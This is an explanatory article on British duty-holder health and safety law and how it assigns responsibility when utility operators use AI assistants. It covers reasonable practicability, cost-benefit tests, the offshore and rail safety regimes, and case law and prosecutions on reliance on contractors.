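# Who is responsible when AI models help run the grid, water and telecoms: the duty-holder approach

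## What does it mean to be the duty-holder?

In British health and safety law, a duty-holder is the person or company that must control a risk and can be prosecuted for not doing enough to control it. The approach rests on one statute, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and covers factories, railways and offshore platforms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, describes a duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. A company that runs an operation keeps its duty when it buys equipment, software or advice from someone else. That principle is the starting point for working out who is responsible when a grid, water or telecom company uses an AI model to help run its network.

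In a hypothetical case, a water company buys an AI assistant for its control room. Before a repair crew opens a section of water main, a controller asks the assistant whether that section is isolated. The assistant relies on an out-of-date procedure and answers that it is. The controller passes this on to the crew, who open the main while it is still under pressure, and a technician is badly hurt.

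Three companies helped produce that answer. The developer trained a general-purpose model, which is an AI model, such as a large language model, designed for many tasks rather than one industrial function. An integrator built the control-room product on top of the model and sold it. The water company is the operator, because it runs the system and gave the product to its controllers. The developer and the integrator are suppliers and may owe duties of their own under section 6 of the Act, which covers people who design and supply articles for use at work. But an inspector would question the water company first.

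### The general duties

Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Two of the examples it lists apply directly to the control room. The employer must provide safe plant and systems of work, and it must give the information, instruction, training and supervision that safety requires. The way controllers confirm that a pipe is isolated is a system of work, and the assistant is now part of it. Teaching controllers to check the assistant's answers against the valve records falls under training and supervision.

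If the injured technician worked for a contractor, section 3 applies instead. It requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so that people it does not employ, including the public, are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* sets out three requirements: a duty-holder, a risk to someone who is not its employee, and a link between that risk and the conduct of the duty-holder's business. Whether an activity counts as part of the business depends on the facts, as the courts established in a case about contractors. HSE treats control over the working conditions and the place of work as very important, though not always decisive. A water company that decides when its mains may be opened has a good deal of control over both.

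HSE does not apply section 3 to nuisance or loss of amenity with no health or safety implications. Section 3 could therefore cover a telecom failure that puts someone's health at risk, but not one that only interrupts television for an evening. Operators' legal duties to keep essential services running come from other statutes.

The Act sets out what duty-holders must achieve and lets them choose how. Neither section mentions pumps, valves or software. HSE argues that this goal-setting approach gives industry a stable framework, lets companies choose proportionate measures and leaves room for new technology. However, some high-risk activities have specific rules, and some may go ahead only with HSE's consent or after the operator has written a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the operation is acceptably safe.

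Because the Act sets goals, Parliament did not have to foresee AI assistants for the Act to cover them. The drawback for the water company is that sections 2 and 3 do not specify how many checks an AI system's advice needs before a crew relies on it, which depends almost entirely on what is "reasonably practicable".

### Edwards and the weighing of risk against cost

The Court of Appeal gave those words their meaning in 1949, 25 years before the Act. *Edwards v National Coal Board* concerned a timberman, Joseph Edwards, who was killed at Marine Colliery when a large mass of material fell from the side of the roadway he was walking along. The wall was hard fireclay, unsupported by timber or lining, and it contained a hidden defect that miners call a glassy slant. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, as CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards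 v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach.

Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a computation in which the owner weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice the precaution would require, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner need not take the precaution if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. He also said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so the owner does not have to take every possible precaution. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) reproduces a further passage for pipeline operators, under which cost carries less weight as the risk increases.

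An ordinary business case supports a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. Under Edwards, the company may have to take the measure even when its costs are higher, unless they are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its own inspectors, gives two extreme illustrations. It would plainly be disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the engineers' name for the level of risk that meets the SFAIRP standard. HSE treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

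### The test as a sum

The rule fits on one line. The duty-holder must take a precaution unless

**C > D × B**

where C is the cost of the precaution, B is the money value of the risk it removes, and D is the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the excess is gross.

Andy Rushton, then a specialist inspector at HSE, worked through an example for pipeline operators. In Rushton (2006), in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, the precaution eliminates a hazard completely, so the benefit is the whole of the harm that the company would otherwise expect:

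- The accident has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year.
- The plant has 20 years to run.
- The accident would kill 2 people.
- The value of preventing one death is £1.3 million.

Multiplying the first three figures gives 0.0001 × 20 × 2 = 0.004 "theoretical" lives saved over the life of the plant. At £1.3 million each, that is £5,200, which Rushton rounds to £5,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, spending less than about £50,000 over the 20 years is proportionate. If the precaution costs £30,000, the company must take it, even though it costs about six times the benefit. If it costs £200,000, the company has a defensible reason to refuse.

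Rushton limits C to the duty-holder's own costs of installation, operation, training, maintenance and lost production. He subtracts any savings the measure brings and excludes "gold plated" versions of it. B covers deaths, injuries and ill health and, where appropriate, the cost of evacuation and emergency services.

Choosing D is much less straightforward. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis say that it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations matter. Instead, there are rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers chemical plants and other major hazards, uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, where the risk is close to what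 HSE considers broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable. Rushton puts that upper boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the broadly acceptable level at 1 in a million. He says the factor is rarely above about 30.

These choices can decide whether a precaution is compulsory. With a factor of 2, the limit in Rushton's example falls from about £50,000 to about £10,000, so the £30,000 precaution is no longer required. The limit also depends on how many people are in danger. In another of Rushton's examples, an accident of the same frequency at a tank of toxic material might kill about 50 people. The expected loss over the same 20 years is 0.1 lives, worth £130,000, and a factor of 10 would justify spending up to £1.3 million.

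This calculation is only as reliable as its least certain input, which is usually the accident frequency. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors that an estimate of this frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In Rushton's example, a tenfold error in either direction would change the limit to roughly £5,000 or £500,000. HSE therefore expects companies to vary their assumptions and check whether the answer changes, particularly when they are using the calculation to justify doing nothing. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could harm many people, HSE expects them to err on the side of caution and take measures that look reasonable at first sight.

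### Why most cases never reach the sum

In the great majority of cases, nobody does this calculation. HSE first asks whether the duty-holder has followed relevant good practice. Good practice means the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. These come from approved codes, HSE guidance, published standards and established industry practice, and HSE decides on them after discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and others. A company that wants to use a different method has to show that it controls the risk at least as well.

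For major hazards, good practice is the minimum. An operator cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less, and HSE does not accept such analysis as the sole argument for any decision. Once good practice is in place, Rushton reduces the remaining work to two questions the company should ask itself: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? His impression was that cost-benefit analysis supports perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for going further.

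There are also limits on what HSE can demand. An unusually strict control adopted by a few companies does not become the legal standard for everyone, at least until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. HSE also tells its own staff that accidents will sometimes happen even when a company has reduced a risk as low as reasonably practicable, so the technician's injury does not by itself prove that the water company broke the law.

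When a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE advises following existing good practice as far as it applies, then comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, from first principles. Existing good practice already covers much of the work in a control room. Water companies had ways of proving that a pipe was isolated long before they had AI assistants, and an operator that let an assistant replace those methods would have to show that the new arrangement was at least as safe.

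### Who has to prove what

In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove everything, but section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts part of the burden on the accused, who must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". In 1975 an MP asked the government to move that burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable because their statutory duty required it (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*).

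The prosecution must still prove part of the case, and the House of Lords decided what that involves in *R v Chargot* (2008). Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Limited, died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck. According to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse*, the issue was whether the prosecution had to identify particular acts or omissions by the employer, or only had to show that a risk of injury existed. The Lords held that showing the risk was enough. CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's note on the judgment, reports that the accident itself can be evidence of the risk. The Lords also required the risk to be material, meaning that a reasonable person would appreciate it and take steps to guard against it.

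The offence is therefore exposing people to a material risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the technician had noticed the pressure gauge and walked away unharmed, the water company could still face prosecution. If he was hurt, the prosecution can use the injury as evidence of the risk, and would not need to show which line of the assistant's instructions was wrong or why the model gave that answer. The company would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

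Defendants have challenged this arrangement as unfair, without success. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* describes a ruling that the burden in section 40 is justified, necessary and proportionate. Part of the reasoning was that the enforcing authority may not know the relevant facts, especially in cases involving "state of the art technology", while the defendant knows what it did to avoid the risk. But when the technology is a model that another company trained, the water company may know no more than HSE does about why the assistant gave its answer. It does know what tests it ran, what it told its controllers and which checks it kept or dropped, and section 40 requires it to prove those facts. Its ignorance of how the model works is not a defence in itself, and may well lead a court to expect more checks around the model.

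### HSE's position on AI

In its current statement on AI, HSE says that existing law covers it, because the Act sets objectives without prescribing methods and so applies whatever technology an employer uses. An employer must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. It must then put controls in place, including against cyber attack, to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and that companies will manage it like any other. HSE's reading of the Act does not bind a court, but it follows naturally from the wording of sections 2 and 3.

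The statement lacks detail about what counts as enough. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, a commitment absent from HSE's December 2025 version. HSE is also paying for research into "cognitive offloading", people's habit of leaving their thinking to a tool, in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. As part of that project, it invited engineers and safety professionals in March to describe how they use AI in safety-related work (*Health and safety updates*, 2026). Because HSE is still asking how people use these tools, it is probably some way from recognising a settled good practice for them. Until it does, operators will have to do more of the reasoning from first principles themselves.

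It is also debatable whether responsibility should start with the operator. HSE's central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. One could say that the operator created the risk by putting an AI assistant in a control room, or that the developer did by training a model that gives confident wrong answers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) leans towards holding the developer responsible. The committee of MPs and peers found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the danger. The report covers discrimination, privacy and redress rather than industrial accidents, and a water company has much more control over its own pipes than a small employer has over a recruitment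 tool. But the point about who can spot the danger still applies to operators, because general-purpose models differ from the software they are used to buying.

A conventional pump controller follows rules written by an engineer, such as stopping the pump when the water in the tank reaches a set height. The operator can list the inputs, test the program against a specification, and normally expect the same output from the same inputs. The program stays the same until someone changes it. A general-purpose model has no such rules. The developer trains it on vast amounts of data, adjusting billions of numerical values until the outputs are good enough, and nobody, including the developer, can reliably tell from those values why the model gave a particular answer. Users can type anything into it, so no test can cover every input. It may answer the same question differently when the wording changes,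 and sometimes even when it doesn't. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change it without any change to the operator's own equipment. Errors can also be harder to notice, because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, whereas a broken sensor often produces an obviously impossible reading.

This makes B in the formula hard to estimate, because nobody has a long record of how often such an assistant misleads a controller in a way that could injure someone. That difficulty matters mainly for expensive precautions. It takes only a few minutes for a controller to confirm the valve positions from an independent source before a crew opens a main, and a company that skipped that step would struggle to show gross disproportion at any plausible frequency of error.

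## How do the rail and offshore regimes make operators answer for what others supply?

Rail and offshore operators must set out in advance how they will control the risks of their operations, including risks from contractors and bought-in equipment. This is stricter than the regime for ordinary employers, who may not have to explain their precautions to anyone until an inspector arrives. The offshore rules followed a disaster in which a contractor's unfinished job played a central part.

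### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, worked out the most likely sequence of events. The day shift had taken a pump out of service, and a specialist contractor had removed its pressure safety valve for overhaul. The contractor did not refit the valve that evening and left a metal cover over the open pipework. When a second pump failed during the night, the night shift tried to restart the first one without knowing that the valve was missing. Flammable liquid leaked at the cover and ignited.

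Cullen criticised Occidental's shift handovers and its permit-to-work system, the procedure an operator uses to authorise each job and record the state of the equipment. The contractor had done the work on the valve, but both systems were Occidental's. The repair crew in the hypothetical water company faces a similar danger, because it depends on someone else's account of which equipment is safe to open.

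Before the disaster, offshore law was largely prescriptive, with detailed rules for particular kinds of equipment. Approved bodies surveyed each installation and issued a certificate of fitness. An operator could follow the rules and hold a valid certificate without working out how a fire would spread across its platform. Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, the most important being that every operator should prepare a safety case. He saw the safety case first as a way for the company to satisfy itself that its operation was safe, and second as a document for the regulator. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The first safety case regulations followed in 1992.

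### The offshore safety case, step by step

The current version is the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. According to Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, their main aim is to reduce the risk that major accidents pose to the offshore workforce, though they also cover pollution.

The duty-holder for a production installation is its operator, and the duty-holder for a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, is its owner. Each installation therefore has one company as its duty-holder, however many contractors work on board. That company must have a corporate policy for preventing major accidents, and Schedule 1 to the Regulations requires it to address company officers' responsibility for continuously making sure that the policy works as intended.

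Before it starts operating, the duty-holder must demonstrate in its safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them to the standard the law requires. For most purposes, that standard is "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The duty-holder must also show that its management system is good enough to keep the installation within the law and to manage its arrangements with contractors and subcontractors.

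An offshore installation cannot operate until HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, working jointly, have accepted its safety case. Acceptance means that the regulators are satisfied with the duty-holder's approach and expect that approach to control the risks if the duty-holder follows it. It does not certify the equipment or transfer any responsibility to HSE. The duty-holder must then follow the procedures described in the safety case.

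**Independent verification.** The duty-holder must list its safety-critical elements, which are the parts of the installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Examples include fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves, and the definition expressly includes computer programs. An independent and competent person, usually called the verifier, comments on the list and then examines whether the elements are suitable and stay in good condition. The verifier can work for the same company, but not if their responsibility for an item might compromise their judgement. The duty-holder must record any reservations the verifier has, and still answers for an element after the verifier has approved it.

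Whether an AI assistant belongs on the list would depend on what it is used for. If a crew opened gas pipework relying only on the assistant's answer, the operator would struggle to deny that a wrong answer could contribute substantially to a major accident. Even an assistant that only summarised handover notes might pose a risk, because the handover on Piper Alpha was one of the points where information about the missing valve was lost.

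**Changes.** The duty-holder must keep the safety case up to date and review it thoroughly at least every five years. It must submit any revision that would materially change the case, normally at least three months ahead, and wait for the regulator to accept it. A change is material, broadly, if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the earlier version. A routine software patch would rarely do that, but replacing an engineer's isolation check with an AI assistant probably would. The operator makes the first judgement, but it cannot judge a change it does not know about, and a developer can update a model on its own servers. The operator would therefore need the supplier to agree to give notice of updates or to keep the version fixed.

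### Rail: management systems, certificates and cooperation

Britain's railways also used safety cases until 2006, when the *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) replaced them with a system of certificates. The Regulations place duties mainly on the companies that run trains and on infrastructure managers, which run the track and stations. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail safety regulator, enforces the Regulations.

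Rail operators and infrastructure managers must each have a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures they use to control risk. Its written description must show who is responsible for what, how managers at each level keep control and how the workforce takes part. To operate on the main line, a train company needs a safety certificate and an infrastructure manager needs a safety authorisation. Both must explain to the rail regulator, ORR, how their management system allows them to run safely, and ORR checks that the system is effective. Tramways and other slow systems do not need a certificate, but they still need a written safety management system.

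Operators of light rail, metros and other railways off the main line must take a project through safety verification if new or altered vehicles or infrastructure would create a significant new risk. An independent competent person must be involved, but as offshore, the operator remains responsible for making sure that the project is safe. ORR similarly states in a research tender that it does not own or manage health and safety risk on the railway.

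A railway has many duty-holders, and at a large station several of them may have almost identical responsibilities. The Regulations therefore require duty-holders to cooperate. RSSB, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, says this approach assumes that the whole system will be safe if every duty-holder manages its own part safely and cooperates when asked. In RSSB's view, this works well at clearly defined boundaries, such as between track and train, but less well for sharing data and knowledge across the industry.

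General-purpose models seem likely to expose that weakness. Two companies can write down and measure the dimensions of the boundary between a wheel and a rail, but a control-room assistant will accept a question about almost anything. The developer, which may never have dealt with a railway, has the information an operator most needs, such as how the model fails and what changed in the latest version. The operator's duty does not cancel the duties of other companies. RSSB also points out that legal responsibility for some of the industry's main risks can fall to manufacturers, suppliers and contractors.

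### The common safety method for a significant change

When a mainline railway company wants to make a change that affects safety, it must apply the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment. This began as a European regulation, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The company making the change, which the method calls the proposer, goes through these steps:

1. It decides whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, how easily it can monitor and reverse the change, and whether earlier small changes add up to a large one.
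2. If the change is significant, it defines the system and identifies the hazards.
3. For each hazard, it shows that the risk is acceptable in one of three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparison with a similar system already in safe use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.
4. It keeps a record of the hazards and of who is responsible for controlling each one.
5. An independent assessment body examines the work and reports on it.
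6. The proposer declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards to an acceptable level.

If a train company introduced an AI assistant for its signallers or controllers, the change would score high on novelty and complexity. The company could reverse it easily if it had kept the old procedure and the staff who knew how to use it. The change's score on consequences would depend on whether anyone could act on the assistant's advice without a separate check. If the company concluded that the change was not significant, it would still have to do an ordinary risk assessment under the 2006 Regulations.

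The third step would be awkward because there is no settled code of practice for a general-purpose model in this role and probably no similar system with a long safe record. That leaves explicit estimation, for which the method provides some numerical design targets for technical systems. Where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure rate of no more than one per billion operating hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous running. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate for a language model by testing it. The practical answer is to use the model only where an independent check or an engineered safeguard stands between its failure and an accident.

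The method explicitly requires the proposer to make sure that the risks its suppliers and their subcontractors introduce are managed to the same standard. The proposer may use its contracts to make these companies take part in the assessment. A railway that bought an AI assistant without securing the supplier's participation would still have to complete the assessment, but with less information.

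### ORR's position on AI

The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has decided not to write special rules for AI. ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) describes the regulator's role as ensuring that the use of AI in regulated activities stays "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with existing legal obligations. ORR says duty-holders should bring the safety risks of digital systems, including AI, fully into their safety management systems and manage them in the same way as traditional risks. It also wants manufacturers and duty-holders to cooperate more closely on these risks.

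The plan set a deadline of September 2026 for a digital safety strategy and a more detailed chapter on digital risk. Updated guidance on how the 2006 Regulations and the common safety method apply to AI was to follow by the end of the year. The guidance stems from ORR's 2025 review of the Regulations. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* reports that the review found the framework was working well, but recommended that the Department for Transport consult on making human and organisational factors a required part of domestic operators' safety management systems. Such a requirement could matter more than any rule about software for a tool whose main danger is that people believe it too readily. The review also found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance.

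"In the same way as traditional risks" is a sound principle, but it does not specify how much evidence a train company should demand from an AI supplier. ORR's article on cyber security describes its work with RSSB on a standard for how railway clients gain confidence in high-integrity software. That is useful for signalling software built to a specification, but it is less clear how much of it would apply to a general-purpose model.

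### Octel: a contractor's work can be the operator's undertaking

Neither set of Regulations covers a water main or a telephone exchange, but the general duties in the 1974 Act do. The courts have had to decide how far those duties extend when a company leaves a job to someone else. People in safety management sometimes say that the operator is responsible whatever the supplier promises. The case law gives stronger support to the claim that the operator is responsible than to the claim that the supplier's promises make no difference.

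The leading case is *R v Associated Octel*. Octel ran a large chemical plant at Ellesmere Port. During the plant's annual shutdown in June 1990, it hired a specialist firm, Resin Glass Products, to repair the lining of a tank. One of the firm's employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone, which he kept in an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke and ignited the vapour, and the flash fire burned him badly.

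As The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) recounts, Octel argued that it had no case to answer because the accident came from the way the contractor did its work, which Octel had no right to control. The House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Hoffmann said that it confused vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for someone else's wrong, with the duty under section 3, which requires the employer itself to conduct its own undertaking safely. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, which included having the tank repaired. An employer that engages a contractor for such work must therefore "stipulate for whatever conditions" are needed to avoid the risks and are reasonably practicable.

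Octel's permit-to-work system required its engineers to consider the precautions for each job, but the prosecution produced evidence that people went through it in a perfunctory way. Octel had given Mr Cuthbert protective clothing and a face mask, but not a special air lamp, a closed container for the acetone or forced ventilation for the tank. Octel could have provided these without knowing more than its contractor about tank linings.

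On this reasoning, deciding when a main is safe to open is part of running a water network. If the water company uses an integrator's product to help make that decision, the decision remains part of its undertaking, and so do the arrangements under which controllers rely on the product. Lord Hoffmann treated what counts as part of an undertaking as a question of fact for the jury in each case, and some supplier activities would fall outside it. The company's choice to use the model could fairly be described as part of its undertaking, but it would be hard to say the same of the developer's work in training the model, long before the company became a customer.

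### Nelson: when a company has done enough

In Octel, the Lords settled who owed the duty but did not decide whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had earlier observed that an employer often hires an expert because the expert has skills the employer lacks, including knowledge of the right precautions. In such a case, the court said, trusting the contractor to work safely may be all that the employer can reasonably be required to do. Lord Hoffmann did not comment on that passage, but he accepted that reasonable practicability may limit how far an employer can supervise a specialist.

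The Court of Appeal in *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998) quoted both judgments when it considered a similar problem within a single company. Nelson employed between 800 and 900 gas fitters and had its own training centre. One of its fitters in Swindon disconnected a dangerous gas fire and, as the jury found, left the pipe uncapped. The prosecution accepted that he had the right training, certificates, instructions and equipment. The trial judge nevertheless gave the jury a direction that in effect required them to convict the company if they decided that the fitter had made the mistake.

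The Court of Appeal quashed that conviction. Nelson's counsel accepted that a company cannot delegate its section 3 duty, and the court agreed that the fitters' work was part of Nelson's undertaking. But a worker's carelessness does not by itself prevent the company from showing that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The court said such a company would have to show that the worker had appropriate skill and instruction, a safe system of work, adequate supervision and safe equipment.

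The judgment allows a company to make this argument, but a jury can still reject it. On the same day, the court upheld Nelson's section 3 conviction over a gas cooker in Petersfield, where the householders had smelled gas after the installation. The prosecution made the same concession about the fitters' training in that case, but the Petersfield judge had properly asked the jury whether Nelson had done all that was reasonably practicable, and the jury was not persuaded that it had.

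Another cooker installation in the Nelson appeals, at a house in Waterlooville, is closer to an AI customer's situation. The cooker left the factory with a badly threaded internal connection. According to the evidence, the manufacturer tested its cookers to a standard seven times stricter than the British Standard, and a fitter would have been negligent to interfere with the internal connections. The fitter was expected to test the installation for leaks when he finished, and his defence was that he had left it safe. The jury acquitted him but convicted Nelson of failing to ensure that he complied with the gas regulations. The Court of Appeal quashed that conviction because the verdicts contradicted each other, so it did not rule on when a buyer may trust a sealed component.

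Still, the evidence shows that reasonable trust can be based on a known standard, a factory test that exceeded it, and a simple on-site check that would reveal a leak whatever its cause. An operator buying a general-purpose model currently has no equivalent of the standard or the factory test. An on-site check is often available, since a controller can check the valve positions without knowing anything about the model.

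### HTM and what the company could have foreseen

Regulation 21 of the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* appeared to close off the Nelson argument, because it prevents an employer from using an employee's act or default as a defence. The Court of Appeal considered the point in *R v HTM* (2006). Two employees of HTM, a traffic management company, had died when equipment they were moving touched high-voltage overhead cables. HTM wanted to show that it had trained and instructed the men, and that it could not have foreseen what they did.

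The court allowed the evidence. As CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains, the court treated "so far as is reasonably practicable" as part of the definition of the duty instead of a defence to a breach of it, so regulation 21 did not apply. It also held that foreseeability is relevant to how likely the risk was to result in harm, which is one side of the weighing in *Edwards*. The House of Lords declined to hear HSE's further appeal. CMS expected the ruling to change the outcome of only a few cases, because HSE can usually point to management failings that preceded the employee's mistake.

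Foreseeability has a limited role, as the Court of Appeal showed in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). EGS had installed the electrical components for a set of heavy automatic gates. A nine-year-old boy reached through a gap beside them, pressed the exit button and suffered fatal injuries when the gates opened. The director of EGS said he had expected a narrower gap and had no part in the change of design, and a witness from the trade said putting the button there was common practice. The trial judge stopped this part of the case because he thought the risk too remote. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that the prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that EGS could have foreseen it. Whether the accident was foreseeable could matter later, when EGS tried to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

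The courts have since softened this a little. In the 2011 *Tangerine Confectionery* appeals, discussed in Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the foreseeability of a danger helps to determine whether a material risk exists. The prosecution still does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular accident. So it would not help the water company much to say that nobody could have predicted that the assistant would cite that outdated procedure on that morning. It is common knowledge that language models sometimes give confident wrong answers, and an employer can plan for that danger without being able to predict the next instance.

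### How far an operator can rely on a specialist

Under the cases, an operator cannot delegate its duty under section 3, by contract or otherwise. But reasonable reliance on a competent specialist can be evidence that the operator met the duty, because it bears on what more the operator could practicably have done. The operator must prove on the balance of probabilities that it could not practicably have done more, and the jury decides whether the reliance was reasonable on the facts. A supplier's warranty may let the operator recover some of its losses, but in a criminal court it is at most one piece of evidence, and a weak one if the operator never asked what tests supported it.

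A supplier's expertise also has to match the task. Resin Glass Products specialized in the job Octel gave it, and Octel still lost because it had neglected precautions it could have taken itself. The developer of a general-purpose model specializes in training models and may know nothing about isolating a water main. The integrator may know more, depending on who it employs and whether it has tested the product on the kind of network where controllers will use it. The water company is likely to know its own valves, crews and procedures better than either of them, so it would have very little basis for saying that it relied on an expert on those matters.

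## What have rail and offshore prosecutions shown about reliance on suppliers?

Rail operators have often pleaded guilty to safety offences after accidents in which a contractor did the faulty work. In the main cases, the operator had also failed to set proper standards for the work or to check it afterwards. Courts have convicted contractors too, sometimes with heavier fines. Failures of supplied software have hardly reached the courts. A dangerous software failure on the Cambrian line in Wales led to a detailed investigation but no recorded conviction.

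### Hatfield, Potters Bar and the insolvent contractor

On 17 October 2000, a rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack owned the track and Balfour Beatty maintained it under contract. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and a jury convicted Network Rail, Railtrack's successor. Manslaughter charges failed. In 2005, the judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. The Court of Appeal later reduced Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million, still more than twice Network Rail's. The operator's duty did not relieve its contractor of liability.

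The outcome was different at Potters Bar in Hertfordshire, where faulty points derailed a train in May 2002, killing six passengers and a pedestrian. Railnews (2011) reported that the contractor Jarvis was directly responsible for maintaining the track. The rail regulator began proceedings against Jarvis and Network Rail in 2010, but Jarvis went into administration that year. The regulator then dropped the case against Jarvis as "no longer in the public interest", although there was enough evidence for a conviction, according to SHP's *Rail operator hit with £3m fine over Potters Bar crash*.

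That left Network Rail to face sentencing alone, for failures that dated from Railtrack's time. It pleaded guilty, and in 2011 the judge fined it £3 million. The Irish Times' *Rail firm fined £3m over UK crash* reports that the judge said Railtrack had no specific guidelines for installing, maintaining and inspecting this kind of points. Network Rail was therefore answering for the operator's own failure as well as Jarvis's work. The RMT union objected that the fine would come out of public money meant for the railway.

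Network Rail took day-to-day maintenance in-house in 2004, so it had no maintenance contractor to blame when a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007. Another fault in a set of points caused the derailment, which killed one passenger and injured 86 people. The charge in *Office of Rail Regulation v Network Rail Infrastructure Plc*, set out in Swift (2012), was very similar to the one over Potters Bar. Network Rail had failed to provide suitable standards, procedures, training and resources for inspecting and maintaining the points. It pleaded guilty again and was fined £4 million.

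### Carmont: the drain that Network Rail did not check

On 12 August 2020, heavy rain washed debris out of a drain and onto the railway at Carmont in Aberdeenshire. A train hit the debris and derailed. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, and the other six people on board were injured.

In *HMA v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd*, the sentencing judge traced the accident to the drain's construction (Matthews, 2023). Network Rail had hired Carillion to build the drain to a design by the engineers Ove Arup & Partners. The design changed during the job, but Carillion left out the agreed modifications after a change of engineer and what seems to have been a breakdown in communication. The finished drain also had construction defects. The judge concluded that a drain built to the modified specification would have coped with the rain, and the accident would not have happened.

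Network Rail's offence consisted partly of its own failures after Carillion had finished. It did not check that the drain was properly built, and Railnews (2023) reported that it did not hold a handover meeting. It also left parts of the drain off its asset register, so nobody inspected or maintained them properly. It received reports of problems in 2012, 2013 and 2016 but did not inspect the drain until May 2020, and the judge called that inspection cursory. On the day of the accident, it did not hold the teleconferences that its severe weather warnings called for, and did not impose a speed restriction.

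In mitigation, Network Rail's counsel argued that the drain was not a complex job and that the company had entrusted it to a contractor that had completed many similar projects without incident. An operator that bought an AI product from a well-known developer might make a similar argument. Lord Matthews accepted that the oversights were not deliberate, but he assessed Network Rail's culpability as "high" because it had not taken standard measures and had failed to act on concerns over several years. He fined the company £6.7 million, reduced from £10 million because it pleaded guilty.

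Carillion had gone into liquidation in January 2018, and Network Rail was the only accused. Network Rail pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide whether its trust in Carillion was reasonable. *Nelson* leaves that argument open to a defendant at trial. The Network Rail case suggests that a contractor's good record is weak mitigation when the operator has skipped the handover, the record-keeping and the inspections.

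### Croydon: two companies with one gap between them

Tram Operations Limited (TOL), part of First Group, ran the Croydon tram service in south London and employed the drivers. Transport for London (TfL) was responsible for the infrastructure, and TOL depended on it for tunnels, track and vehicle maintenance. On 9 November 2016, a tram took the sharp bend at Sandilands much too fast and overturned. Seven passengers died and 19 suffered life-changing injuries. A jury later acquitted the driver, who had probably become disoriented in a badly lit tunnel with no signs showing his location.

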